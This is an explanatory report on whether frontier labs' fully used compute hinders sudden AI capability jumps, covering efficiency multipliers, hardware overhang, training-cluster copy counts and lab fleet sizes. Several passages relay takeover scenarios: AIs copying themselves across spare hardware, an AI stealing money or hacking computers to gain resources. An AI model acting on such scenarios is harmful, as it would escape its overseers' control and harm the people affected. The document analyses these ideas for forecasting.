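# Full compute use at AI labs and the cost of redirecting it to a new method

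## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable AI models. They use large numbers of specialised chips, some of which they own and many of which they rent. "Compute" means both the processing capacity of those chips and the amount of calculation done with it. AI improves partly because labs get more compute and partly because researchers find better methods of using it. Some accounts of sudden AI progress depend on better methods. In these accounts, somebody runs a new idea on existing hardware, and the best AI in the world suddenly becomes much better.

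Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab finds a training method that makes each unit of compute ten times as effective, and it works on a small model. The lab would like to train its next large model this way, but all its chips are in use. Some are in the middle of a training run that began weeks ago, others are running colleagues' experiments, and the rest are serving customers. Can the lab use the method this month? If so, outsiders may see AI capability jump within weeks of one person's idea. If not, the lab has to finish, shrink or stop other work first, and a rival may find the same method in the meantime.

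### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. In a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that Anthropic's recent Mythos probably took a little over a thousand times as much (Patel and Greenblatt (2026), *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*).

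A large training run uses many chips together for months. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That was a final training run, which *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes as "the one that produces the model with a name". Labs run experiments before the final run. Greenblatt's example of a very small experiment is training a model about the size of the medium version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on eight H100s. The largest experiments are trial runs that test whether a recipe will hold up before the lab commits to the final run. Labs also train models that they never release and generate artificial data to train on. A lab's R&D compute includes all of this as well as the final runs. Denain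 and Wu found that final runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending at each of the three companies they examined.

Inference means running a trained model. Labs use it to reply to customers, but also for much of their internal work. An AI agent uses inference when it writes code for a researcher. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software reinforces whatever led to success, also uses inference to generate the attempts. A chip running inference may therefore be serving customers or doing R&D, and what a lab would give up by redirecting it depends on which.

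Fleets mix chips of several makes and generations, so comparing them requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the capacity of one H100 at its peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a fleet's H100e by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on specifications, and chips in real use fall short of those by differing amounts, but it is good enough for estimating orders of magnitude, which is mostly what matters here. At the end of 2025, the five frontier labs covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) each had access to between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100e, by median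 estimates.

### What a tenfold method changes

The "ten times" in the opening case is an efficiency multiplier, written *m* from here on. It is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained the idea in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) with invented round numbers. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A method with a multiplier of 2 would then reach 40% for $5 million. Amodei wrote that every frontier lab regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and "every once in a while" finds one of about 10, as in the opening case.

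On Amodei's scale, a multiplier of 10 lifts the $10 million model from 40% to 60%, the same gain as spending ten times as much. Amodei wrote that labs put such savings into smarter models and end up spending more on training, because a more capable system is worth so much to them. Such a discovery therefore increases a lab's demand for chips instead of freeing nine-tenths of them.

Part of the reason a lab can't simply use the small model on which the new method has already worked is that the model was trained with too little compute. If the new method makes compute *m* times as effective, a model trained with an amount *D* is about as good as one trained the old way with *m* × *D*. It overtakes the best existing model, which took an amount *C*, only if *D* is greater than *C*/*m*. An experiment on eight H100s for a day uses 8 chip-days, so a tenfold method produces a model about as good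 as the old method would with 80. Multiplying the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 gives 3.6 million chip-days. To equal that model, the new method would need 360,000 chip-days, or 12,000 H100s for a month. To get the whole benefit, a model as good as the old method would produce with ten times GPT-4.5's compute, the lab would need 120,000 H100s for a month.

That calculation treats *m* as fixed, but it may vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier as a function of scale, *f*(*C*), where training with the new method on compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches training with the old method on compute *C*. The team measured it for the move from the LSTM, an older neural network design, to the transformer, on which today's language models are built. They trained small models of both kinds and compared how much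 compute each needed to reach a given prediction error. At a higher error level, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower one, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much, and extending the curves to the size of training runs common in 2017 gave about 77 times. The last figure is extrapolated from models of at most 29 million parameters, so it is less reliable than the other two. Most of the smaller changes the team tested gave about the same gain at every scale they tried.

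Some methods show little benefit in small tests. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory inside a transformer. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not scarce, and its value became clear only as models grew. By contrast, layer normalization, which steadies training, already helped on the much smaller networks of 2016.

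A gain can also shrink when it is combined with others. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Greenblatt's impression, however, is that machine learning innovations usually stack without interfering with each other. Either way, a researcher with a tenfold gain on a small model does not yet know how large the gain would be on a lab's large model.

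Josephson and Tom Davidson, who builds models of AI progress, disagree about how much compute it takes to find out that a method works. By Josephson's account, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and need not run everything at full size. Josephson grants much of this, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is a lot by the standards of a few years ago. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on who is right, because even a lab that was certain of its tenfold method would have only a small model until it did a large run.

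### The argument in four premises

In this report, a capability jump is a rise in the best available AI capability well above its recent trend. The research project AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. In one series of ratings for chess programs, it finds a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years (AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*). The argument that full compute use hinders such jumps is as follows.

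1. A new method yields a capability jump only when someone runs it on a large amount of compute.
2. That compute is already in use.
3. Moving it to the new method is costly or slow.
4. The cost or delay prevents the jump or shrinks it.

If all four hold, a single discovery cannot produce as large a jump as its multiplier implies, at least while labs keep their chips busy. This argument fails if any of the four is false, although progress might still be smooth for some other reason.

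The first premise has a counterpart in economic models of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capability as the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, where efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A tenfold method multiplies algorithmic efficiency by ten. The resulting capability still depends on how much training compute is available, and the paper lists a shortage of it among the things that could hold capability back. Someone who thinks that a powerful AI could be trained on very little hardware would reject the premise.

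The argument's second premise differs from an older picture, usually called a hardware overhang, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a scenario in which human-level systems need only a small fraction of the easily available computers.

In the third premise, "costly" and "slow" describe different obstacles. A lab might give up a lot of revenue and have its chips the next day, or give up almost none and still wait months while engineers rewrite software for a different cluster. A lab that thinks the discovery is valuable enough will give up the revenue, but spending money may do little to shorten the wait.

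A delay alone is not enough to make the fourth premise true. If the lab takes six months to free its chips and then trains exactly the model it would have trained immediately, outsiders see the same leap six months later. The wait makes the leap smaller only if something else happens during those months, such as other labs raising the trend by their own efforts or the discoverer releasing weaker models built with the new method.

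### Why the answer matters

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) asks whether human-level AI will arrive as "a bolt from the blue" or many years after AI that is nearly as capable. People who work on AI risk have argued about this for well over a decade, and a good deal of planning depends on the answer. The worries in *takes on takeoff*, an online essay, include that safety techniques developed before a jump in capability may stop working after it, and that there may be little or no time between the first clear warning and a catastrophe. According to AI Impacts, a single party could probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else only if there were a large break in the trend. AI Impacts thinks such breaks are rare in technology generally and has found no convincing reason to expect one in AI, though it regards the question as open.

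People who expect jumps have in mind something like the scenario that *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. People who hold this view need to answer the argument that labs' chips are already in full use, because a discovery that had to wait for a large part of a frontier lab's chips would come more slowly and from a larger group.

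People who expect smooth progress usually rely on the argument, made by Christiano (2018) in *Takeoff speeds*, that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If labs' chips are already in full use, they have a second argument, which applies even to an idea with no weaker forerunner, because that idea would also have to wait for chips. But if labs turn out to be able to move compute within days, anyone counting on that wait for some warning will have to do without it.

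The dispute is now more about many new ideas arriving quickly than about one brilliant idea. Greenblatt's median expectation is that AI systems able to match the best human AI researchers would produce four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. AI Impacts would not strictly call that a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, but it grants that a fast enough feedback loop would look much like one to people living through it. Patel had long doubted that progress could go so fast, partly because he expected a shortage of compute to hold it back, but after the debate he thought the speed-up was plausible. If it happened, a lab would have to keep finding compute for new methods, each competing for chips with the previous method and with customers.

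## Hardware overhang: idle machines before the software exists

Patel expected AI research to run short of compute, but around 2010 some of the people who worried about sudden AI progress feared a surplus. They thought computers might keep getting cheaper for decades before anyone learned how to make them intelligent, and that the world would by then have far more hardware than the program needed. "Hardware overhang" originally meant this surplus. With one, whoever discovered the method could run it without taking chips away from anyone else.

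### Cheap computers and missing software

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from an argument by several prominent AI researchers. These researchers argued that computers more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within a few decades, and that somebody would write the software for human-level AI within about two decades after that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. In this literature, a "singularity" is a period of extremely fast change caused by AI. The usual mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next.

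Critics mostly attacked the step from cheap hardware to working software, since people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the talk that he and Shulman had just given, took the criticism seriously. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and twenty times as many people worked in computer science, yet machines had not become correspondingly more intelligent. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often seemed to help more. He suggested that AI may depend on rare insights that have to come one after another. In that case, ten thousand people working for a year would probably get no further than a thousand people working for ten.

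If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, which Sandberg pictured as a successor to Google's servers or to the supercomputer Sequoia. The makers will have little computing power left for more copies, so the supply of new hardware will limit the speed of the intelligence explosion. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving long after it has passed the level that a human-level AI needs. Whoever supplies the last insight can then immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or bigger version. An early singularity should therefore be fairly gradual and a late one very sharp, and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. He wondered whether societies should prepare for a late breakthrough, perhaps even by slowing hardware progress, but doubted that anybody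 would keep up expensive protection against something that looked unlikely.

Neither case includes a training run. In both, people write the software and then need only enough hardware to run it. That was a reasonable way to think about AI in 2010, but it poorly fits models that take far more compute to train than to run. The gap between training and running compute matters a good deal for how many copies the makers of the first such AI can run.

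Later texts also assumed cheap hardware. Salamon (2011), in a short paper from the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, focused mainly on speed. Software can move to any available hardware, so if software is the bottleneck, by the time somebody designs AIs there may be enough hardware to run them much faster than a human brain. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, used the phrase "computing overhang" for a world in which hardware has kept doubling and the algorithms have proved "fiendishly difficult". AIs could then copy themselves "across the hardware base" until they outnumbered people, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster. Neither text explains who owns the computers, what the owners were using them for, or why they would hand them over.

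Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, instead describes a project that has to buy its extra hardware from willing sellers. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the chapter about speed, Bostrom treats the rate at which a system becomes more intelligent as the effort applied to improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Hardware might offer very little resistance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. If the extra demand raised prices, manufacturers would then add capacity.

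The definition in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes hardware that people can "divert" to powerful AI as soon as the software exists, which implies that the hardware had other uses before then. If its owners do repurpose it, there will probably be a great many powerful AIs as soon as there is one. AI Impacts contrasts this with a world in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so powerful AI is very expensive at first and stays rare for a while.

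*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) focuses more on how many organisations could build an AI than on how many AIs there would be. Cheap and abundant hardware might allow a small team, or in the worst case anyone with a personal computer, to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The paper suggests that large, well-funded teams might therefore spend heavily on hardware so that one of them builds it first, but adds that this could also bring dangerous systems sooner. In this scenario the discoverer is an outsider with modest means, whereas the researcher in the opening example works at a frontier lab with a large fleet of machines and has to persuade colleagues to give some of it up.

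### Idle, outbid, or left over from training

*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, reports that researchers were using several definitions of the term and that the writer's own friends disagreed when asked what it meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer thinks this definition is useless unless it specifies how good the methods are, because with good enough methods, people could train a human-level AI on very little hardware.

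The post recommends dropping the term or defining it every time. If it must have a single definition, the writer prefers one about how far labs could quickly scale up their largest training runs. In the discussion below the post, one commenter wanted to keep something closer to the old idea, that one or a few findable insights might let somebody build human-level AI with much less compute than today's largest runs use. Another listed seven things they used the word for, including breakthroughs by people far from the frontier and the difference between the compute needed to build an AI and the compute needed to run it. The thread also includes the useful point that a forecast depends on how much hardware a lab is using and how much it could use if it wanted to, and much less on the world's total supply.

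For the question of whether busy chips prevent sudden jumps, most of these uses come down to three situations.

In the simplest form of hardware overhang, the hardware is idle, so its owner gives up nothing by running a new method on it. If every chip is in use, this kind of overhang does not exist. Some chips are idle or for resale even now, and a pause in AI development or a collapse in investment could free many more. But a lab that is short of compute will not leave much of its own hardware idle.

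More often the hardware is busy with something worth less than the new method. Suppose a chip earns its owner $3 an hour serving customers and would be worth $5 an hour on the new method. The discoverer can get it by offering anything over $3. Bostrom's book and AI Impacts' definition both describe this kind of overhang, and the forum post's preferred definition mostly does too. It can exist when every chip is in use, but the discoverer then has to outbid the current users or, inside its own lab, give up revenue or colleagues' experiments. In early 2023, when the compute for a final training run cost tens of millions of dollars and the largest technology companies were worth about a trillion, a company could easily outbid the other users of many more chips. Even then, money was not the only limit, because a large order of chips takes time to fill. As labs spend more of their money on training,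 they have less left to outbid other users.

A hardware overhang can also arise when training ends, because training a model takes much more compute than running one copy of it. The cluster that trained the model can then run a very large number of copies, even if it was fully in use until that point. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if compute is scarce for building AIs but not for running them, the end of training frees the hardware to run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs.

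Another commenter under *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed separate definitions for before and after AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Before AGI, there is an overhang if somebody could find an algorithm good enough for AGI while labs are still training well below the largest size they could manage. After AGI, the overhang is the difference in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design with the same training compute, once AI systems have had time to improve the algorithms.

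An overhang before AGI lets a new method scale up only if its discoverer can get the extra chips. After AGI, no extra chips are needed because the gain comes from using the same amount of compute more efficiently. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites an estimate by Greenblatt that effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, could rise a million-fold. That might allow a thousand times as many copies of the AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. But training the better designs would take chips away from running the existing ones.

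### How many copies a training cluster can run

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The number of copies a cluster can run at once is its total output in tokens per second divided by the output of each copy. That total is the cluster's peak speed in operations per second, times the fraction of the peak it reaches in practice, divided by the operations needed per token.

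A cluster of 186,000 H100e is roughly two to five times the number of chips in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, and between a tenth and a third of what each of the five frontier labs had at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster's peak is about 1.84 × 10²⁰. Running a model usually achieves only a small part of that peak, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At 10% of peak, the cluster performs 1.84 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second.

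Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter used, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each one. The cluster therefore produces about 92 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone types, the cluster can run about 1.8 million copies at once.

These inputs are all approximate, and the result changes in proportion to each of them. If the model needed twenty times as many operations per token, the cluster could run only 92,000 copies. Serving in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the H100's peak is twice as high, could double the number, and very long documents would lower it. Even so, any cluster that can do the training can run at least thousands of copies. A large training run processes many trillions of tokens in a few months, while a copy writing 50 tokens a second would need more than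 600 years to write one trillion. Processing a token in training also takes about three times as many operations as producing one afterwards.

The lab could also run fewer copies at higher speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts from 30,000 AIs at the level of top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Dividing the 92 million tokens a second from the cluster above among 30,000 copies would give each about 3,100 tokens a second. A copy might not be able to write that fast, because a model produces its tokens one after another and extra chips speed this up only to a point.

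This changes Sandberg's picture of the case in which hardware holds AI back. He expected the makers of the first human-level AI to have used nearly all the hardware they could afford, leaving little for more copies. But if they used that hardware for training, they have plenty for copies as soon as training ends. They could be at the limit of their budget on the last day of training and be running a million copies a week later without buying more chips.

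A lab that uses its whole cluster for training can still run copies of the new model on it once training ends. Customers served on other chips are unaffected. The copies displace only whatever the lab had planned to run on the cluster next, which in a busy lab is probably another training run or a long queue of experiments. If the new model is very valuable, the lab will presumably run the copies instead.

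The leftover cluster does not, however, help a researcher who has a new method and no chips to train with. It becomes available only after somebody has given the method a large training run, which is hard to get. A frontier lab today also already runs a great many copies of its previous model, whereas in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's account the number of human-level AIs goes from zero to more than the human population. When a new model needs about as much compute per token as the old one, the lab can replace the old one with it on the same chips, and the number of copies rises only as far as the lab adds chips to serve them. Any jump would then be in how good each copy is, which depends on the method and the compute used to train it.

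### Whether a surplus makes progress sudden

Even a real surplus of hardware might not produce a jump. A reader commenting under *Superintelligence 6* granted that if a new human-level AI used very little hardware, its makers could cheaply buy much more. But hardware is useful and can partly substitute for good software, the reader argued, so it would be surprising if they were not already using a lot of it. Another commenter thought that overhangs of hardware, and of text for an AI to learn from, would probably have been used up by the time an AI reached human level, and that each could give only one boost anyway. These comments are an early form of the argument that full use prevents jumps, and labs have since behaved much as the two readers expected.

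One person suggested that hardware might be useless until the right algorithm comes along, and then suddenly become very useful. The same person noted that this attributes the jump to a break in the algorithms, and surplus hardware doesn't explain why the algorithms would improve so abruptly. They also suggested that a human-level AI might gain resources by earning or stealing money. That would make a large difference to nine people in a basement, but much less to a project with a government's budget, which a frontier lab more closely resembles.

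The dispute came up again in a 2019 forum exchange. One participant argued that before any AI makes impressive use of surplus hardware, a slightly earlier one will make somewhat worse use of it, perhaps because its algorithms or training data are not quite as good. Progress would then be fast but continuous. The participant contrasted this with hacking, which has an obvious threshold, since an AI either can or can't break into enough computers to start taking over more. The reply was that the earlier AI can't exploit the surplus if it comes before the crucial insight, and that if it comes after, its arrival is itself the sudden jump.

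The objection applies Christiano's general argument for smooth progress to hardware, on the grounds that somebody builds a slightly worse version first. In 2021 comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky agreed that there is usually a slightly worse version but denied that it has a proportionate effect. He argued that an AI with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights does not do 95% of what the final one does. He added that the slightly worse version may not produce the exciting result that leads a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up. In one of his illustrations, a lab has an AI improve its own successor, gets an impressive result, and only then gives the work ten times as much GPU time.

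If that is how labs decide, the objection from 2019 has a gap, because it assumes that the earlier AI gets the same hardware as the later one. That is plausible when hardware is idle, since anyone with a half-working idea can try it at full scale. But when all the hardware is busy, a half-working idea has to compete with work the lab already values, and it may get very little. The next version, though only somewhat better, may get a large share of the lab's chips. Full use could therefore make progress less smooth by keeping each method's runs small until it has proved itself. How much this matters depends on whether labs allocate chips gradually, giving a method a somewhat larger run after each encouraging result, or in a few big decisions. Labs certainly do some gradual allocation, since they test promising recipes in trial runs of increasing size.

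Another objection accepts that the best AIs use a large share of the available hardware but denies that this keeps change gradual. According to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, some people worried about AI used to think it might be good to advance AI as fast as possible. The best AIs would then always need a large part of the world's hardware, so no single breakthrough could release thousands of powerful, fast-thinking AIs at once, and people would have time to adapt. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for moving fast. Yudkowsky and Soares call the reason hollow because Altman then hurried to build far more hardware. That is evidence against his sincerity, or at least his consistency, but it doesn't refute the argument.

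Their reply to the argument is that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence took many generations and had no sudden break, but it was still too quick by evolutionary standards for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a significant part of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster. In his 2008 post *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky had already written that he expected one break when an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do. He also suspected that a well-designed AI could think much faster than a person on a mid-sized computer cluster. If he is right, whether the rest of the world's chips are busy hardly matters.

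Christiano does not think the chimpanzee comparison carries over to AI. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a technological civilisation, so that ability could rise suddenly as a side effect of something else. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every step, so their usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows what is possible. A fairly small change to a brain that had evolved for chimpanzee life produced one that could handle a vast range of new problems, and a small change to an AI might do the same. A single example cannot settle this. It does show that a small change in design can sometimes have enormous effects, so gradual progress is not guaranteed, but it does not show that AI has a similar threshold ahead of it.

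Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI must have a lot of room to become more efficient, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison is fair for an AI that needs the whole data centre to itself, but misleading for a model that runs in many copies. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips in the cluster above would draw about 130 megawatts. Divided among 1.8 million copies, that is around 70 watts each, close to what a human body uses at rest. This figure leaves out cooling and the energy used for training, and a copy may do more or less work than a person. Even so, the difference in power use between a copy and a person is far smaller than the difference between a city and a light bulb.

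The threshold reply also assumes that a large population of AIs can make rapid progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds some empirical support for this. If AI takes over AI research, the feedback from better AI to faster research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason for caution. Doubling the number of factories can double the output of goods, whereas two research teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would have. A million copies of one model are useful to research only to the extent that somebody can divide the work among them and combine the results. This is Sandberg's old worry about insights that have to come in sequence.

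If the copies do improve the algorithms, a lab may not have to wait for anyone to release hardware before using them. It could install the more efficient software on the chips already running the AI and get more or faster copies overnight, avoiding most of the cost of moving compute between uses. But if an improvement required training a new model, the lab would have to stop some of its copies to make room for the training run.

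*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines Sandberg's two cases in one mathematical model. At each moment, running an AI of a given capability must take no more compute than existing infrastructure can supply. The model then varies the physical headroom, which is the ratio of supply to need, so a value below 1 means a shortage. With a headroom of 8, infrastructure stays ahead of the software throughout, much as in the older idea of an overhang. With a headroom of 0.75, compute runs short before the software would otherwise have reached AGI, and both AGI and superintelligence arrive later. In the model, the shortage limits which capabilities people can deploy but does not directly weaken the feedback from AI of a given capability improving itself. In a real lab it probably would, because human and AI researchers need some of the same chips for their experiments.

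## How frontier labs use their compute and what "full" means

The argument's second premise is that the compute a new method needs is already in use, but "in use" can mean several things. A lab can be short of compute while some of its chips are still in crates and others sit idle until a researcher fixes a bug. How much compute the discoverer of a new method could get, and how soon, depends on which of these chips count as in use.

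### Following 100 chips

Suppose a lab has contracts for 100 chips. The table tracks them through seven levels at which someone could call the fleet full. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Level | What a chip needs in order to count | Chips out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted | The lab has a right to it, now or later | 100 |
| Delivered | It has arrived at a data centre | 70 |
| Powered | It has electricity, cooling and a network connection, and it works | 60 |
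| Assigned | A particular team or product has the use of it | 57 |
| Running a job | A program occupies it at this moment | 50 |
| Doing useful arithmetic | It is performing operations that the model needs | 50 at a quarter of peak speed, equal to 12.5 at full speed |
| In its most valuable use | No other job would be worth more to the lab | 40 |

Someone who wants to start a training run this month cannot use the 30 chips that have not arrived. Compute contracts can begin years after they are signed, so the size of a lab's deals is a poor measure of how much compute it can use today.

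Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In May 2025, CoreWeave reported that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips start one quarter after they are sold, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. Between a fifth and two-fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold may therefore not have been running yet. The share is this high because sales were growing fast, which meant that many of the chips were very new.

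In the example, three of the 60 working chips are unassigned. They might be spares that replace failed machines, or new chips that managers have not yet assigned. A discoverer could use these without taking any from a colleague, but a lab that is short of compute will keep few chips unassigned. Assignments can also change. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic built over several years to choose which make of chip runs each of its workloads, across several cloud companies.

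Seven more chips are assigned to someone but aren't running anything. One researcher may have left some idle overnight, another may be holding some until enough neighbouring chips come free for a bigger run, and a product team may be keeping some ready for a rush of customers. Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute, let alone how often each part is idle, so outsiders can only guess how much assigned compute sits idle.

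The last level matters most for sudden progress, and it does not depend on what the chips are physically doing. In the example, 50 chips are running jobs, and the lab's managers would leave 40 of them alone if they ranked every job again. Then somebody finds a method that makes training ten times as effective. The 50 chips are still running the same jobs, but the managers might now leave only 20 alone, because the other 30 jobs would be worth less to the lab than the new method.

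### How much arithmetic a busy chip does

Engineers usually measure useful arithmetic by model FLOP utilization, or MFU. It is the number of operations that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the number the chips could have performed in the same time at their peak speed:

MFU = FLOP the model requires ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds)

A chip at 30% MFU stays on for the other 70% of the time, but spends much of it waiting for data from memory or other chips. Some programs also repeat calculations to save memory, and MFU doesn't count the repeats.

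Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 15 to 35% for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. They assume a lower range for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix, because much of it is inference, which uses a chip's arithmetic less efficiently than training does.

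Denain and Wu chose these assumptions for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. American labs with better hardware probably do somewhat better.

Differences in MFU greatly change how long a training run occupies a lab's chips. Epoch AI's low estimate of the training compute for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is 10²⁵ FLOP. At an MFU of 35%, that training would take 8 million H100-hours, or 33 days on 10,000 chips. At 15%, it would take 78 days on the same number of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $16 million at 35% MFU and $37 million at 15%.

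A lab whose chips run at 30% of their peak does not have the other 70% of its capacity to spare. When a chip's arithmetic units are idle because they are waiting for memory, another team usually can't use them, because its job would need the same memory. The lab can write better software to raise MFU from 20% to 30%, which gives 50% more arithmetic from the same hardware without stopping anyone's work. But that takes engineers' time, and a lab that could do it easily would probably have done it already.

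Low MFU can also reduce the gain from a new method. Engineers have tuned the old method's software for years, and the new method's software may run inefficiently at first. Suppose the new method needs a tenth of the arithmetic but reaches only 10% of peak speed, where the old one reached 30%. Until engineers improve the code, it cuts chip time by a factor of about 3.3 instead of 10.

Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do. Denain and Wu list waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging among the reasons. A researcher might start a run in the evening, find the next morning that it crashed at midnight, and spend until lunch working out why. Before a final run, the lab has already settled the recipe, and it has more to lose if the chips stop. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour's stoppage would cost the lab $100,000 on a run using 50,000 chips, compared with $16 on an experiment using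 eight.

This affects how to read the figures on where compute goes, because nearly all of them measure spending. If a lab spends 10% of its R&D money on final runs, and those runs get twice as much arithmetic per dollar as everything else, they account for about 18% of the arithmetic. At three times as much, they account for 25%. But spending is the better guide for someone who wants to take over chips, because an idle chip in a researcher's allocation costs as much as a busy one and is at least as easy to take away.

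### How large the fleets are

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 cover five labs. SpaceXAI is the AI lab that belongs to SpaceX and was formerly xAI.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
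| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly published its capacity over time, which it gives in gigawatts of electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100e using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. Power tripled each year, but computing capacity roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The estimates imply that OpenAI needed around 1,550 watts for each H100e at the end of 2024 and 1,100 a year later. An estimate based on press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 gives a broadly similar fleet size.

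The evidence on Anthropic is less direct. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and one Amazon campus in Indiana held chips for Anthropic equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's, which seems low for a fleet about two-thirds the size. Epoch AI suggests that much of the spending may have come late in the year.

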